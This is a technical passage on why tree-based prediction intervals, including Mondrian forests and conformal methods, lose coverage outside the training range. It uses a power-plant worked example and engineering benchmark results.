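Mondrian forests, which Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh adapted to regression in 2016, treat distant inputs differently. Each node stores the smallest box that contains its training points. During training, the tree cuts these boxes at random places, so its thresholds lie inside the data like those of other trees. The difference is in the prediction step, which allows for the possibility that a further cut would have separated the new input from the node's box. For a node with box limits $l_d$ and $u_d$ on feature $d$, the probability of such a cut is

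$$p(x) = 1 - e^{-\Delta\,\eta(x)}, \qquad \eta(x) = \sum_d \left(\max\{x_d - u_d, 0\} + \max\{l_d - x_d, 0\}\right)$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the total distance by which $x$ lies outside the box, and $\Delta$ is a random quantity from the tree's construction that tends to be smaller for larger boxes. If $x$ is inside the box, $\eta(x)$ and the probability are both zero. The clipped-point argument does not apply because the prediction depends on distance as well as leaves.

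In the eight-hour example, the first node's box runs from 4 °C to 24 °C, so $\Delta$ averages 1/20. At that average, the probability that an input separates from all the data is about 5% at 25 °C and 50% at 38 °C, and it approaches 100% farther from the box. An input that separates at the first node gets its prediction from the prior.

The interval can therefore widen with distance, but only up to the width that the prior implies, and its centre moves towards the prior mean. If the prior has the mean and variance of the eight training responses, the 95% interval far from the data runs from about 435 to 494 MW. Its 59 MW width would be a useful warning, but the interval still misses the 411 MW expected at 38 °C. In a heatwave, the centre also rises towards the prior mean of 464.5 MW while the true output falls.

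The experimental evidence on Mondrian forests is mixed. On Kim and Choi's five points, the Mondrian forest differed from the Gaussian process as much as BART did, and they remark that all the tree models they tested give too little uncertainty outside the training range. They attribute the Mondrian forest's result to resampling, which leaves some trees with too few of the points. But it did well in some of their optimisation tests, so they count it among the models that capture some epistemic uncertainty. Krokidas and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Mondrian forests matched or beat SMAC on four optimisation problems and gave better probabilistic predictions of flight delays than a large-scale approximation to a Gaussian process. None of these experiments measured how often a Mondrian forest's intervals contain the response at a known distance outside the training range.

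## Why conformal calibration does not restore coverage

Conformal prediction sets an interval's width from the model's errors on held-out data, whereas the methods so far take it from the training data or the fitted models themselves. The conformal coverage guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, including tree ensembles, but it requires new data to be exchangeable with the held-out data. Heatwave hours are not exchangeable with held-out hours from cooler weather, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

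### Exchangeability and the split conformal method

Data are exchangeable if they are equally likely to arrive in any order, as with independent draws from one distribution or cards dealt from a shuffled deck. So if eleven errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, the eleventh is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

Data can fail this condition without any extrapolation. Lawal and colleagues note that sensor readings from an engine the model has trained on are easier to predict than readings from a new engine. Errors on held-out readings from the training engines are therefore smaller than the errors to expect on a new engine, a problem that holding out whole engines solves.

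The simplest version of the method is split conformal prediction, which Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe step by step. The user divides the records at random into a training set and a calibration set, and fits the model to the training set alone. Each of the $n$ calibration points then gives an absolute residual

$$R_i = |Y_i - \hat Y(X_i)|$$

The interval at a new input $x$ is $\hat Y(x) \pm R_{(k)}$, where $R_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest residual and $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.

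This example uses the four-leaf tree grown on eight hours of plant data and a calibration set of ten further invented hours from the same weather.

| Temperature | Output | Tree's prediction | Absolute residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 486 MW | 484 MW | 2 MW |
| 7 °C | 477 MW | 484 MW | 7 MW |
| 9 °C | 473 MW | 472 MW | 1 MW |
| 11 °C | 475 MW | 472 MW | 3 MW |
| 13 °C | 464 MW | 472 MW | 8 MW |
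| 15 °C | 463 MW | 458 MW | 5 MW |
| 17 °C | 454 MW | 458 MW | 4 MW |
| 19 °C | 449 MW | 458 MW | 9 MW |
| 21 °C | 454 MW | 444 MW | 10 MW |
| 23 °C | 438 MW | 444 MW | 6 MW |

For an 80% interval, $11 \times 0.8 = 8.8$, which rounds up to $k = 9$, so the margin is the ninth smallest residual, 9 MW. The interval for an hour at 23 °C is 435 to 453 MW. A 95% interval would need an eleventh residual, but there are only ten, so its margin is infinite. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration points.

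The guarantee follows from the ranks of the residuals. A new output falls inside its 80% interval exactly when its residual is no larger than the ninth smallest of the ten calibration residuals, which means it is among the nine smallest of all eleven. If the eleven are exchangeable, the probability is 9/11, or about 82%. In general, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$, and without ties it is at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. The guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy, because a worse model has larger residuals and so gets wider intervals.

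### Where the held-out errors come from

At 38 °C the tree still predicts 444 MW while the mean output is 411 MW, so the new residual is about 33 MW. With 4 MW of noise, this residual is almost certain to be larger than all ten calibration residuals. Its rank is therefore almost always eleventh, instead of equally likely to be any of the eleven, and coverage is practically zero.

The calibration residuals correctly measure the tree's errors between 5 °C and 23 °C, where its predictions were roughly right. Ten thousand more hours of data from the same weather would only make those measurements more precise. The review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise states that conformal intervals do not control how a model extrapolates outside the support of the calibration data.

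Losing exchangeability removes the coverage guarantee, but coverage does not always fall. In *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, Badkul and Xie (2025) used a neural network to predict how strongly small molecules bind to proteins. They tested it on molecules whose core structures (scaffolds) differed from those in the training data. Plain split conformal intervals had 91% coverage against a target of 90%, although Badkul and Xie note that theory does not guarantee this. One possible reason is that the calibration molecules also had scaffolds that were new to the network, so their residuals already measured its errors on unfamiliar scaffolds.

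The equivalent for the power plant would be ten calibration hours at about 38 °C. Their residuals would be close to 33 MW, the margin would be roughly 37 MW, and the interval would again have at least 80% coverage for hours like those. Split conformal prediction can correct for a badly wrong tree if the calibration data contain those errors.

### What the variants return for a tree model

Several variants of the basic method let the interval width vary with the input, but none of them changes the result at 38 °C if they use ordinary tree models.

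**Conformalised quantile regression.** This method starts from a lower and an upper quantile model, $\hat q_{lo}$ and $\hat q_{hi}$, and uses the calibration set to correct them. The score of a calibration point is

$$E_i = \max\{\hat q_{lo}(X_i) - Y_i,\; Y_i - \hat q_{hi}(X_i)\}$$

which is positive if the response lies outside the band and negative if it lies inside. The final interval moves both ends outwards by the $k$-th smallest score, or inwards if that score is negative.

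In the earlier quantile boosting example, the lower end of the 80% band was 442 MW for all hours above 14 °C. The upper end, calculated the same way, is 460 MW. Below 14 °C the band is 470 to 486 MW. The ninth smallest of the ten calibration scores is 4 MW, from the hour at 23 °C, so the interval for every hour above 14 °C becomes 438 to 464 MW. Because the method widens the band by the same amount at every temperature, the interval still doesn't change past the last split.

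Conformal calibration can scale residuals by estimated difficulty, using a second model, $\hat\sigma(x)$, to predict the size of the first model's error. The calibration scores are $R_i/\hat\sigma(X_i)$, and the margin at $x$ is $\hat\sigma(x)$ times their $k$-th smallest value. If $\hat\sigma$ is also a forest or a boosted model, the margin at 38 °C equals the margin at 24 °C.

The small tree also illustrates a weakness that Romano and colleagues identify. The difficulty model learns from training errors, which are smaller than errors on new data because fitting minimised them. Here, every training hour is exactly 2 MW from its leaf's prediction, so $\hat\sigma$ is 2 MW everywhere. The ninth smallest scaled score is 4.5, so the margin is $4.5 \times 2 = 9$ MW, the same as without scaling.

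When new data resemble the training data, scaling the residuals or conformalising quantiles can clearly shorten the intervals. Across eleven datasets with random splits, Romano and colleagues found that forest intervals had an average length of 2.24 with plain residuals, 1.82 with scaled residuals and 1.41 with conformalised quantiles. All three methods had coverage close to the 90% target.

**Calibration within leaves.** A single tree can have a separate margin in each leaf, calculated only from the calibration points that fall there. *Beyond Point Prediction* (Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) does this for small, readable trees built from the splits of a forest. Coverage holds in each leaf if the data are exchangeable within it and it has at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration points, which is four for 80% intervals. The hottest leaf in the example has only two calibration hours,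 so its margin is infinite. The interval is also infinite for an ordinary hour at 21 °C, so its width does not distinguish the heatwave from ordinary conditions.

This approach doesn't work for a boosted model, which has so many combinations of leaves that most would contain no calibration points. *LoBoost* (Santos, Coscrato and colleagues, 2026) instead forms larger groups of inputs that reach the same leaves in the first few trees, which usually make the largest corrections. It keeps dividing each group, one tree at a time, until the group has too few calibration points, then merges small groups with those whose leaves are most similar. Each final group gets its own margin.

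If the small tree's leaves are merged into one group below 14 °C and one above, each group has five calibration hours. The 80% margin is then the largest residual in the group, 8 MW for the cold hours and 10 MW for the warm ones. An hour at 38 °C falls in the same leaf as one at 24 °C, so it gets the warm group's 10 MW margin and an interval of 434 to 454 MW.

When an input's sequence of leaves matches no group from the calibration data, as can happen in a gap between training points, LoBoost uses the overall margin from the whole calibration set. The interval therefore has a typical width, even though the algorithm has found no comparable calibration point. This rule is reasonable for ordinary test data, where such inputs should be rare. In random-split tests, Santos and colleagues found that LoBoost had a better interval score than plain split conformal prediction on most of eleven datasets,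 though it was slightly worse on the power-plant data (14.54 against 14.51).

Holding out a calibration set leaves less data for training. The jackknife+ (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019, *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*) avoids this by fitting the model $n$ times, each time without one training point. Let $\hat Y_{-i}$ be the model fitted without point $i$, and let $R_i$ be its absolute error on that point. The lower end of the interval is a low quantile of the $n$ values $\hat Y_{-i}(x) - R_i$, and the upper end is a high quantile of $\hat Y_{-i}(x) + R_i$. If the data are exchangeable, coverage is at least $1 - 2\alpha$ for any fitting method that ignores the order of the data, and in practice it is usually close to $1-\alpha$.

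With a tree model, each $\hat Y_{-i}$ is trained on a subset of the same hours, so its last split also lies within the training range. All $n$ predictions are therefore the same at 38 °C as at 24 °C, and the residuals do not depend on $x$. In a forest, the trees trained without point $i$ can serve as $\hat Y_{-i}$, as in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020). For the earlier forest of four trees, this gives an interval of 436 to 466 MW at both temperatures.

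| Method | 80% interval at 24 °C and at 38 °C |
|---|---|
| Absolute residuals | 435 to 453 MW |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 438 to 464 MW |
| Scaled residuals | 435 to 453 MW |
| Groups of leaves | 434 to 454 MW |
| Jackknife+ with four trees | 436 to 466 MW |

Even the lowest of these lower bounds is 23 MW above the mean output at 38 °C, a gap of almost six times the standard deviation of the noise.

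### An apparent counterexample

Scaled conformal intervals around a tree model sometimes widen for unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, built a system that rates summaries of news articles. For each aspect of quality, such as coherence, a language model answers 16 to 24 yes-or-no questions about the summary. Boosted trees, fitted to the average human rating, turn the answers into a score from 1 to 5, and scaled conformal prediction adds a 90% interval. As a test, Nguyen and Ghose flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers in real sets. The intervals widened as more answers were flipped.

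This result is compatible with the clipped-point argument, which does not cover new combinations of in-range values. The system stores each answer as 0 or 1, so flipping answers keeps every value in range and only the combination is new. Even 16 questions allow 65,536 combinations, and real summaries probably produce a small fraction of them. A flipped set of answers can reach different leaves from the original, so both the predicted score and the estimated difficulty can change.

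A value outside the training range would behave differently. Suppose the language model could also answer "not applicable", stored as 2, and no training summary had that answer. Every split on the question would send a 2 the same way as a 1, which stands for "yes". The interval would be the same as if each "not applicable" were a "yes", however many questions had the new answer.

A new combination of feature values does not always widen the interval either. Like NGBoost in a gap in the training data, a boosted difficulty model adds up effects that it learned separately, so two values that are each associated with smaller errors can together produce a very narrow interval.

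Width is also a poor measure of how much has changed. If every answer for a good summary is "yes", flipping them all makes every answer "no". Very bad summaries may well have the same answers, in which case the interval could be narrow again.

The test does not establish coverage for the flipped answers. Nguyen and Ghose report coverage close to 90% on real test summaries, but a flipped set of answers describes no actual summary, so it has no human rating to compare with the interval. The wider intervals suggest that the system can react to odd combinations of answers, but it is unknown whether they are wide enough.

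### Reweighting the held-out errors

If hot hours are rare in the records but common in deployment, a sensible correction is to give more weight to the calibration residuals from hot hours. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a method with a guarantee. It uses the density ratio $w(x)$ between deployment and training. The share of weight for calibration point $i$ and the share for the new input $x$ are

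$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{new}(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

The margin is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a distribution that puts probability $p_i(x)$ on each residual $R_i$ and $p_{new}(x)$ on infinity.

These weights are right because each is the probability that a given point is the new one, if we receive all eleven points without being told which is new. Under exchangeability, each probability is 1/11. Under covariate shift, the probabilities are proportional to $w$, because a point is more likely to be the new one if its input is more common in deployment than in training. The new point's residual is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. Plain split conformal prediction does the same with equal weights, which is why its rank uses $n+1$ instead of $n$.

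In the ten-hour example, suppose deployment is warmer, so that hours below 14 °C have a density ratio of 0.5 and most hours above that have a ratio of 1.5. The five cold and five warm calibration hours then have a total weight of 10. Suppose also that hours at 24 °C are rare enough in the records to have a ratio of 3.

| New hour | Its own weight | Its share of the total | 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
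| 10 °C | 0.5 | 5% | 9 MW |
| 21 °C | 1.5 | 13% | 10 MW |
| 24 °C | 3 | 23% | infinite |
| 38 °C | unbounded | 100% | infinite |

For the hour at 21 °C, the total weight is 11.5, and the margin has to account for 80% of it, or 9.2. Residuals of up to 9 MW have a combined weight of 8.5, so the margin rises to the next residual, 10 MW. For the hour at 24 °C, all ten residuals make up only 77% of the total, so no finite margin reaches 80%. In general, the interval is infinite whenever the new input's share of the total weight exceeds $\alpha$.

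At 38 °C the training density is zero and the ratio has no upper limit. The guarantee does not cover this case because it requires that any input possible in deployment also be possible in training. As the ratio grows, the new input's share approaches 100% and the interval becomes infinite at any useful coverage level. Lawal and colleagues count an infinite interval as an abstention, which they consider correct when the calibration data contain no information about the errors to expect. In their tests, the method abstained on almost all extrapolated points.

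Of the methods in this section, only this one can give different interval widths at 38 °C and 24 °C with an ordinary tree model. Its density ratio depends on the temperature itself, so the width no longer depends only on which leaves the input falls into. But any finite interval is still centred on the tree model's prediction, so the method cannot move the centre towards 411 MW. In some cases it gives no finite interval at all.

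An infinite interval can be made finite if the response has known limits. *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) points out that cutting an interval at such limits preserves its coverage, though the result may be uninformative. The plant's output must lie between zero and full capacity, so the engineer could replace the infinite interval with that range. It would contain the true output but be useless for scheduling.

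### Effective sample size

Weighting has a cost even where training and deployment overlap, because a few heavily weighted residuals come to determine the margin. A common measure of this is the effective sample size

$$n_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i} w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_{i} w(X_i)^2}$$

which equals $n$ if all weights are the same and is close to 1 if one point has nearly all the weight. In the ten-hour example it is $100/12.5 = 8$.

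The loss grows quickly with the size of the shift. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, shows that when the mean of a normally distributed feature moves by $\mu$ standard deviations, the effective size is about $n e^{-\mu^2}$. With 500 calibration points, this is 184 for a shift of one standard deviation, 9 for two and 1 for two and a half. In a simulation with 500 points and a shift about as severe as two and a half standard deviations, 38% of the test inputs had infinite intervals. Pournaderi also proves that, for a fixed score, no other rule for choosing the margin can avoid this loss of precision on every problem.

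In practice the density ratio is unknown, so it is usually estimated with a classifier that separates training inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives input $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$ of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$, up to a constant that cancels out. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this with a linear model on measurements of aircraft-wing noise, where the training and deployment inputs overlapped. Plain conformal intervals had 82.2% coverage against a target of 90%. Exact weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and estimated weights raised it to 91.0%.

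When they used a forest as the classifier, its probability was sometimes exactly 1, which makes the ratio infinite, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This was harmless in their experiment, but in a heatwave it could remove the warning. The limit caps every weight at 99. If the deployment period also includes many ordinary hours, the calibration weights might average about 1. Then 1,881 calibration hours are enough to bring any new input's share of the total weight down to 5%, and the method returns a finite 95% interval at 38 °C, centred on 444 MW.

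Even when the ratio is exact, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets (*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, 2026), so a user's particular set can give coverage below the target. A small effective sample size makes such shortfalls larger and more common.

Because large shifts reduce precision so much, Pournaderi proposes calculating the weights from fewer features. A shift in a feature that has no effect on the response does not matter, so leaving that feature out of the weights restores the lost precision. In the simulation, keeping one well-chosen combination of features reduced the share of infinite intervals from 38% to 8%, with average coverage of 92.3% for a 90% target. However, leaving out a feature that does affect the response can make the intervals wrong. If the engineer left temperature out of the weights, a heatwave with ordinary pressure, humidity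 and vacuum would produce ordinary weights, and the interval would again be finite and about 33 MW too high.

### Why input weights cannot correct a conditional shift

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) states that weighted conformal prediction requires an accurate density ratio and an unchanged relation between input and response. If the relation changes, the calibration residuals are wrong for the new conditions at every input, and no choice of weights on the inputs shows by how much.

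Suppose unrecorded dirt in the compressor reduces the plant's output by 12 MW while the weather stays the same. The inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment, so every density ratio is 1 and the weighted interval equals the plain one. At 23 °C it still runs from 435 to 453 MW, but the mean output has fallen from 444 to 432 MW. With 4 MW of noise, coverage drops from 98% to 23%. The interval stays finite, so the engineer does not get the warning that an abstention would give.

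A covariate shift can turn into a conditional shift when a feature is missing. Pournaderi gives an example with two inputs, each making up half of the training data. The response averages 0 at the first and 3 at the second, and only the first occurs in deployment. If the recorded features distinguish the two inputs, this is a covariate shift, and weights of 2 and 0 correct it. If the only recorded feature has the same value for both, its distribution stays the same while the response changes from an even mixture around 0 and 3 to a single group around 0. Weights based on that feature cannot separate the two groups.

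Dirt on the compressor is a missing feature of this kind. If the engineer measured it and the calibration data included some dirty hours, weighting could work. Without that measurement, a method can detect the change only from the dirty plant's outputs, for instance by updating the interval as they arrive.

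## Coverage measured when models are tested beyond their training range

The drop in coverage beyond the last split depends on the slope of the response, the noise and the distance of the new inputs, so measuring its usual size requires tests on real data. Most benchmarks of prediction intervals split their data at random, which tests a model on inputs like its training data. Lawal and colleagues instead compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets split along variables such as temperature, speed and time.

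### Twelve methods, seven datasets and three degrees of shift

Six of the methods use trees: NGBoost, a quantile forest, a pair of LightGBM quantile models, split conformal prediction around a LightGBM model, conformalised quantile regression, and conformalised quantile regression with density-ratio weights. Four others use neural networks and two use Gaussian processes. All the methods aim for 95% coverage.

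Each method was tested at three degrees of shift. The mildest test used a random sample from the training conditions. Under soft shift, the test data were concentrated towards one end of the chosen variable but overlapped the training data. Under hard shift, five of the datasets had no overlap on that variable, so every test point required extrapolation. The other two datasets, on aircraft engines and the air-quality sensor, had conditional shifts with widely overlapping inputs.

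| Dataset | Response | Training data | Hard-shift test data | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Cured for up to 28 days | Cured for longer | 3.6-fold |
| Energy | Heating load | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6-fold |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4-fold |
| Yacht | Hull resistance | Froude number up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 | 70-fold |
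| Naval | Compressor wear | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14-fold |
| Aircraft engines | Remaining life | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4-fold |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2-fold |

The Froude number is a hull's speed adjusted for its length. The last column compares the root-mean-square error of the point predictions under hard shift with the error on familiar data. It gives the median over 11 methods, leaving out the weighted one, which can abstain.

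Lawal and colleagues ran every test with five random seeds, which changed the data split, the calibration set and the networks' starting weights. They trained on at most 3,000 rows and tuned each method on training data alone, since an engineer would have no outputs from the new conditions.

### Coverage of the tree-based intervals

On familiar data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test points on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a finite interval. Most tree-based methods were in the lower half of that range.

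| Method | Familiar data | Soft shift | Hard shift, all seven datasets | Hard shift, five extrapolation datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.32 |
| LightGBM quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.39 to 0.55 |

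The seven-dataset averages overstate coverage under extrapolation because they include two datasets with conditional shifts, which were much milder. Across all 11 methods, coverage averaged 0.81 on those two datasets and 0.46 on the five extrapolation datasets. The last column of the table gives the possible range of each tree method's average coverage on the five extrapolation datasets, calculated by subtracting the limits for the other two from the method's seven-dataset total. For every method, coverage was between 0.53 and 0.99 on the engine data and between 0.71 and 0.92 on the air-quality data. Split conformal prediction covered 0.94 of the engine readings, which narrows its range to between 0.29 and 0.35.

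On the Energy data, the quantile forest, NGBoost and the LightGBM quantile models each covered 2% of the 240 test designs. Split conformal prediction covered 3% and conformalised quantile regression 4%. The tree predictions stayed at the level learned at 25% glazing, which was 2.6 kWh/m² too low. That error is only about a tenth of the response, but the data come from a building simulator and have little scatter, so the intervals were narrow and almost every response fell outside them.

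On the Yacht dataset, where every tree-based method had a coverage of 0.00, the typical error was 70 times larger than on data within the training range. A margin learned from errors within that range would have had to be about 70 times wider to maintain coverage.

Coverage was near zero on Energy and Yacht, so the tree methods must have done better on the other three extrapolation datasets. Over Concrete, Naval and the power plant, the quantile forest's coverage averaged at least 0.62, while NGBoost's averaged at most about 0.53. The power plant was probably one of the easier cases, since its errors grew by a factor of only 1.4. If the mean moved by the same amount at every test point, that growth would mean a shift of about one noise standard deviation, for which the coverage formula gives 0.83. Many of the hottest 25% of hours are only slightly hotter than the training data, so this test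 is much less extreme than a forecast for 38 °C from a model trained on nothing above 24 °C.

The same calculation gives practically zero for a 5.6-fold growth in error, close to what the trees managed on Energy. For the two-fold growth on the air-quality data it gives 0.59, which is too pessimistic, as every method covered at least 0.71. The larger errors there may have been concentrated in a minority of hours. Across all 77 combinations of method and dataset, growth in point error predicted the loss of coverage fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.74. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the cases in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.)

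Under soft shift, the tree methods' average coverage fell by at most 0.07, but coverage in the worst subgroup was 0.72 for NGBoost and the LightGBM quantiles, 0.79 for split conformal prediction, 0.83 for conformalised quantile regression and 0.87 for the quantile forest. On Concrete, Yacht and Naval, the subgroups were bands of the shift variable, and coverage was lowest in the band furthest from most of the training data. Coverage can therefore start to fall before the inputs leave the training range.

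On the air-quality data, coverage fell when the season changed and stayed down. In a single-seed run, the monthly coverage of conformalised quantile regression was between 0.86 and 0.93 from December to March. All four methods in that run had covered 0.93 to 0.97 of held-out hours from before December, so an operator who checked coverage on those earlier months would have had no warning of the drop.

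### Trees against neural networks and Gaussian processes

Other models also lost coverage under hard shift, and some made much larger errors than the tree-based models. The table gives averages over all seven datasets, with widths and errors as fractions of the range of the response. The last column is the average rank on the Winkler score, where 1 is the best of 11.

| Method | Coverage | Width | Point error | Winkler rank |
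|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.185 | 7.9 |
| Split conformal | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.180 | 6.0 |
| LightGBM quantiles | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.190 | 7.1 |
| Quantile forest | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.186 | 4.4 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.190 | 5.0 |
| Quantile neural network | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.391 | 7.0 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.303 | 7.0 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.362 | 6.0 |
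| Network with random dropout | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.229 | 4.9 |
| Gaussian process | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.209 | 5.7 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.214 | 5.0 |

The five tree-based methods had the five lowest point errors. Their flat predictions are wrong if the response keeps changing, but the error grows no faster than the response does. A neural network continues some trend, and if that trend is wrong, its error can be larger than that of a flat prediction. On the Energy dataset the trend was roughly right, and the ensemble of networks predicted 24.5 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, closer to the observed 25.4 than the trees' 22.8. The ensemble's high average error must therefore come from other datasets.

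The tree methods have such similar point errors that their coverage differs mostly because their intervals differ in width. In the table, each tree method with wider intervals also has higher coverage, from NGBoost at the low end to conformalised quantile regression at the high end.

*Filter-Coupled Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression for S–N Curve Prediction*, however, reports lower point error for a Gaussian process than for a random forest or a boosted model. The mean of the Gaussian process follows Basquin's law, a standard formula for how long a material survives repeated stress. The data were 81 fatigue curves for plastics reinforced with glass fibre. On whole curves left out of training, the Gaussian process had an $R^2$ of 0.649 (1 is a perfect fit), against 0.573 for boosting and 0.521 for the forest. Trees may therefore have the lowest error only when the alternatives lack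 a good physical formula. The left-out curves need not lie beyond the training range, and the comparison did not measure the coverage of tree intervals.

Gaussian processes had the highest coverage in the benchmark, with intervals more than half as wide as the range of the response. On Energy, the Gaussian process had a worse point prediction than the trees (21.9 kWh/m²) because it reverted towards its prior mean. It still covered 48% of the designs, compared with 2% for the quantile forest, because its interval had widened. The conformal version covered 72%.

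How much a Gaussian process's intervals widen depends on how quickly its kernel decays with distance. With one standard kernel, the intervals covered every test point on Naval, but they were twice as wide as the range of the response, too wide for planning maintenance. The conformal version covered only 0.32 of the test points on Yacht, and on the air-quality data the two Gaussian process methods had the lowest coverage of any method, 0.71 to 0.72.

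Simulations in *TabPFN* (2025) also show that a Gaussian process can be badly overconfident. With training inputs between −1 and 1, its intervals covered less than 72% of responses at inputs outside that range when the true function was linear, and less than 9% when it was quadratic. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data, had much better-calibrated intervals in the same test.

No method in the benchmark was reliably best. Tree-based methods had the lowest Winkler score on four of the seven datasets, but only two of those, Concrete and Naval, were extrapolations. The ensemble of networks scored best on Energy, the quantile network on the power plant, and the conformal Gaussian process on Yacht, where its coverage was only 0.32. The quantile forest had the best average rank, but a test found no systematic differences between the methods ($p = 0.63$), though with only seven datasets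 it could easily have missed a real one. The results don't justify replacing a forest with a particular alternative for every extrapolation problem, and the forest's good Winkler rank doesn't make its 95% intervals trustworthy.

### Whether rescaling could repair the widths

If a method's intervals are too narrow in new conditions, an obvious fix is to multiply them all by the same factor. This works best if the method already gives wider intervals where its errors are larger. Lawal and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation between interval width and absolute error under hard shift.

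For the ensemble of networks, the median correlation across the datasets was 0.65, although coverage was only 0.60. The networks disagreed more where they were more wrong, but their intervals were still too narrow. An engineer with some measured outputs from the new conditions could widen the intervals until they covered 95% and still see which forecasts were least certain.

Split conformal prediction has a constant width, so its correlation was close to zero. The quantile forest and the LightGBM quantile models reached 0.22 to 0.23. With measured outputs from the new conditions, these methods' intervals could be widened enough to restore average coverage too. But split conformal intervals would then have the same very large width for every input, and the quantile methods would mostly add width for inputs that don't need it.

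In either case, the rescaling factor has to be estimated from data. The ensemble's intervals already covered 0.96 of outcomes on familiar data, so calibrating the factor on that data would leave them about as narrow as before. Rescaling could plausibly repair the ensemble's intervals, but Lawal and colleagues did not test it.

*Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models (2025)* includes a small medical example of interval widths that respond to unusual inputs. Of the five patients with the widest neural-network intervals, two had extremely high glucose and three had unusually high white-cell counts. According to the paper, random forests may give overly narrow intervals in such cases, but it includes no coverage figures to test this.

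### Abstention by weighted conformal prediction

On the five extrapolation datasets, weighted conformalised quantile regression abstained on an average of 98% of test points by giving infinite intervals. On Energy, Yacht and Naval, it abstained on every point. All the other methods in the benchmark gave finite intervals without a basis for them.

The few finite intervals the method gave were not always reliable. On Concrete, it gave finite intervals for 3% of the points, about eight per seed, and covered only 0.67 of those. On the power plant data, it gave them for 5%, about 100 per seed, and covered 0.93. The true density ratio is infinite at all these points, but the method estimates the ratio with a smooth classifier, which can assign a moderate value to an input just outside the training range. The method then treats that input as if the calibration data were informative about it.

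Under the conditional shifts, it abstained less often, on 37% of the engine readings and 68% of the air-quality hours. Its coverage on the remaining points was 0.97 and 0.95, respectively. No theorem guarantees this coverage under a conditional shift, but these shifts were mild enough for it to hold.

The method also abstained often under soft shift where the calibration sets were small. It abstained on 26% of the Concrete points, 54% of the Energy points and 76% of the Yacht points, where the effective sample sizes were 38, 12 and 7. On the four datasets with effective sizes above 120, it abstained on at most 1%. Better estimates of the density ratio would not have reduced abstention. Lawal and colleagues knew the exact ratio for six datasets because they had designed the shift, and the method abstained on 28% of points with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones.

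They recommend monitoring the effective sample size, which is sensible under soft shift but does not detect extrapolation. On Naval under hard shift, the method abstained on every point even though the effective size was 86. On Concrete, it answered most points with an effective size of 38. The intervals on Naval were infinite because of the new point's own weight, which the effective size leaves out.

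### Tuning on the training data

Tuning improved the intervals where the test data resembled the training data and made no consistent difference elsewhere. Lawal and colleagues compared the gain in Winkler score on held-out training data with the gain on each test set. The rank correlation between the two gains was 0.33 on familiar data, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. The tuned model beat the default settings in 59% of cases on familiar data, but in 49% under hard shift.

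This is unsurprising for tree models, since no setting makes an ordinary tree's prediction change past its last split. NGBoost's scores still improved by a median of 5% under hard shift, while conformalised quantile regression's worsened by 2%.

Tuning a Gaussian process could greatly raise or lower its coverage. The kernel that did best on the training data reduced the conformal version's coverage on Naval from 1.00 to 0.54 and raised it on Energy from 0.25 to 0.72. Both kernels fitted the training data, which gave no evidence of how quickly correlations should fade in a region without data.

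### Limits of the benchmark

Each dataset has one shift variable and one threshold, so the coverage figures apply to particular distances beyond the training range. A different threshold for curing age or ship speed would have given different average coverage, so a figure such as 0.48 for split conformal prediction depends on the threshold as well as the method.

The study also uses only four datasets, all fairly clean. Three come from simulators and one from towing-tank tests. Simulated responses often have little noise, and narrow intervals lose coverage sooner, so these datasets may overstate the loss in noisier applications. Repeating each test with five seeds shows that the losses do not depend on a single split, but it does not extend the results to other engineering problems. Lawal and colleagues also tried only eight settings for most methods and only the 95% level. The size of the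 typical loss is therefore uncertain.

### A range hold-out in polymer chemistry

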